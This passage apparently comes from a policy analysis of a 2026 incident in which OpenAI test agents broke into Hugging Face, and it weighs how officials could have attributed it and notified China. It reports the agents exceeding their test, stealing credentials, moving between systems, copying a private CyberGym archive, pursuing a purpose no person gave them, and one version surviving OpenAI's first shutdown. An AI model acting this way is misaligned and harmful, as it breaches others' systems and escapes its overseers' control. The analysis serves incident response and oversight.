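| What Hugging Face reported | A developer's test that strayed | Criminals | A hostile state | An AI system acting against its operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of actions at machine speed | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
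| Theft of credentials and movement between internal systems | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Software apparently built on security research tools | Expected | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| No tampering with public models or software | Expected | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The first two rows don't help distinguish between the explanations, and the last two are only weak evidence of a stray test. Most officials would probably have kept their initial view, and few would have given much weight to an accident at a leading laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all had agents stray from tests in 2026, so the next time a skilled AI intruder appears without an obvious motive, officials should consider this explanation far more likely than they would have before.

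The true explanation also belonged in two columns, because the event began as a test that strayed and turned into agents pursuing a purpose that no person had given them. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them, so the event does not meet the strict definition of loss of control. But stopping them took more than one attempt. On 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of research models, and on 29 July it found another version still running.

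Knowing what the agents took would also have helped a great deal. They had copied a private archive belonging to CyberGym, another test of AI hacking skills. Criminals would normally prefer something they could sell, and a state would have better uses for such a capable intruder. Hugging Face mentioned internal datasets in its disclosure but did not say which ones. What an intruder takes may be more informative than how it got in, so a victim that cannot publish such details could still pass them to investigators.

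The evidence was split among several parties. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done, but not why. OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning and messages, but did not know until 20 July that they were connected to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Outside services held the accounts that the agents had used for storage and for relaying traffic. The FBI had a report from Hugging Face, and foreign governments had only a blog post.

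The best second source was therefore inside OpenAI, so the most useful call on 16 July would have been within the United States. American officials could have sent every large AI developer in the country a short list of traces and asked each to search its test systems for a match. OpenAI would have had a good chance of finding one that day, three days before its own alarm went off. Hugging Face was right to remove the intruder before anyone knew whose it was, because it lost little by doing so.

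No US-China incident channel existed in July, and under some descriptions of the present one, which cover incidents involving a country's own models, Washington could not have known until 20 July that it applied. But a call to Beijing on 16 July could still have done some good. Hugging Face thought that the model might be open-weight, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. Some American officials might have suspected China, and Chinese officials might have expected them to. The notice could have read as follows:

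| Part of the notice | What Washington could have said on 16 July |
|---|---|
| What happened | AI agents broke into an American AI platform. The platform has removed them from its systems. |
| What is unknown | Which model they used, who ran it, and whether it is active elsewhere. |
| What Washington is not saying | It is not accusing China or any Chinese company. |
| What it is asking | Have Chinese networks seen the same traces? Has a Chinese laboratory lost track of an agent during a test? |
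| What comes next | Another call within 24 hours, even if there is no news. |

A Chinese denial would have carried little weight. A match between the traces and Chinese logs would have shown that the event was bigger than anyone thought. The traces could have been sent to China as hashes, and China's developers could have tested their own models.

The third line of the notice would have been the most valuable in a week when the two countries were already quarrelling about AI. The second line would have been the easiest to get wrong, because an official who read Hugging Face's post in a hurry might have told Beijing that the incident was over while the agents were still active in OpenAI's systems. Washington would then have had to call back on 20 July to say that the intruder was American, on 28 July to say that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services, and on 29 July to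 report the version that OpenAI had overlooked. Beijing might have found these corrections alarming unless both sides had agreed beforehand that a first report is nearly always incomplete.
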